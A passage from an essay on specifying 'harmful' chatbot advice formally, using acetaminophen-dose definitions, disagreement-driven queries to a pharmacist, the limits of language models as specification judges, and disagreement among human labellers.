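- C: the answer recommends a dose above the limit for the customer's weight, up to a maximum of 4 grams a day.

The system then looks for answers that the definitions classify differently, and asks a pharmacist about them:

| Answer | A | B | C | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Taking 10 grams a day can destroy your liver." | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
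| "Take 3 grams a day", to a child who weighs 25 kg | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |

The first case rules out A and the second rules out B, which leaves C. The pharmacist had to judge only two pieces of advice and didn't need to read the definitions. If each case ruled out half of the remaining definitions, ten cases would be enough to choose among about a thousand.

This uses people's time much better than labelling random examples, most of which would not distinguish between the definitions. But people label only the cases where the definitions disagree. Suppose an adult with liver disease asks for advice and the chatbot recommends 3 grams a day. All three definitions classify this as harmless, so the pharmacist never reviews it. The definition that remains is the best of those the model proposed, but it may still be a bad one. Definitions from several models might share fewer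 mistakes, but, as with two detectors trained on similar photographs, we couldn't assume that their errors were independent.

C isn't a complete formal definition either, because "recommends" still needs one. "You could take 6 grams, but I wouldn't" mentions a dose without recommending it, and a computer would probably need a trained classifier to recognise this.

A language model could answer the questions more cheaply than the pharmacist, but it could miss errors. "Verus-SpecGym" reports that 191 of the 527 specifications by GPT-5.3-Codex that compiled failed at least one test. When the researchers used the same model to judge the specifications, it approved 49 of those 191. Zheng and colleagues argue that language models can help to draft specifications, but that engineers should not treat the models as an authority on whether the specifications are right.

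TiCoder also relies on a single user who knows what the program should do. People may disagree about what is harmful, and they are likely to do so in the cases where plausible definitions give different results. If one pharmacist considers it harmful to tell a customer the lethal dose and another considers it a useful warning, the system will produce a different definition for each. A theorem can use only one of these definitions, unless it requires the chatbot to satisfy both.
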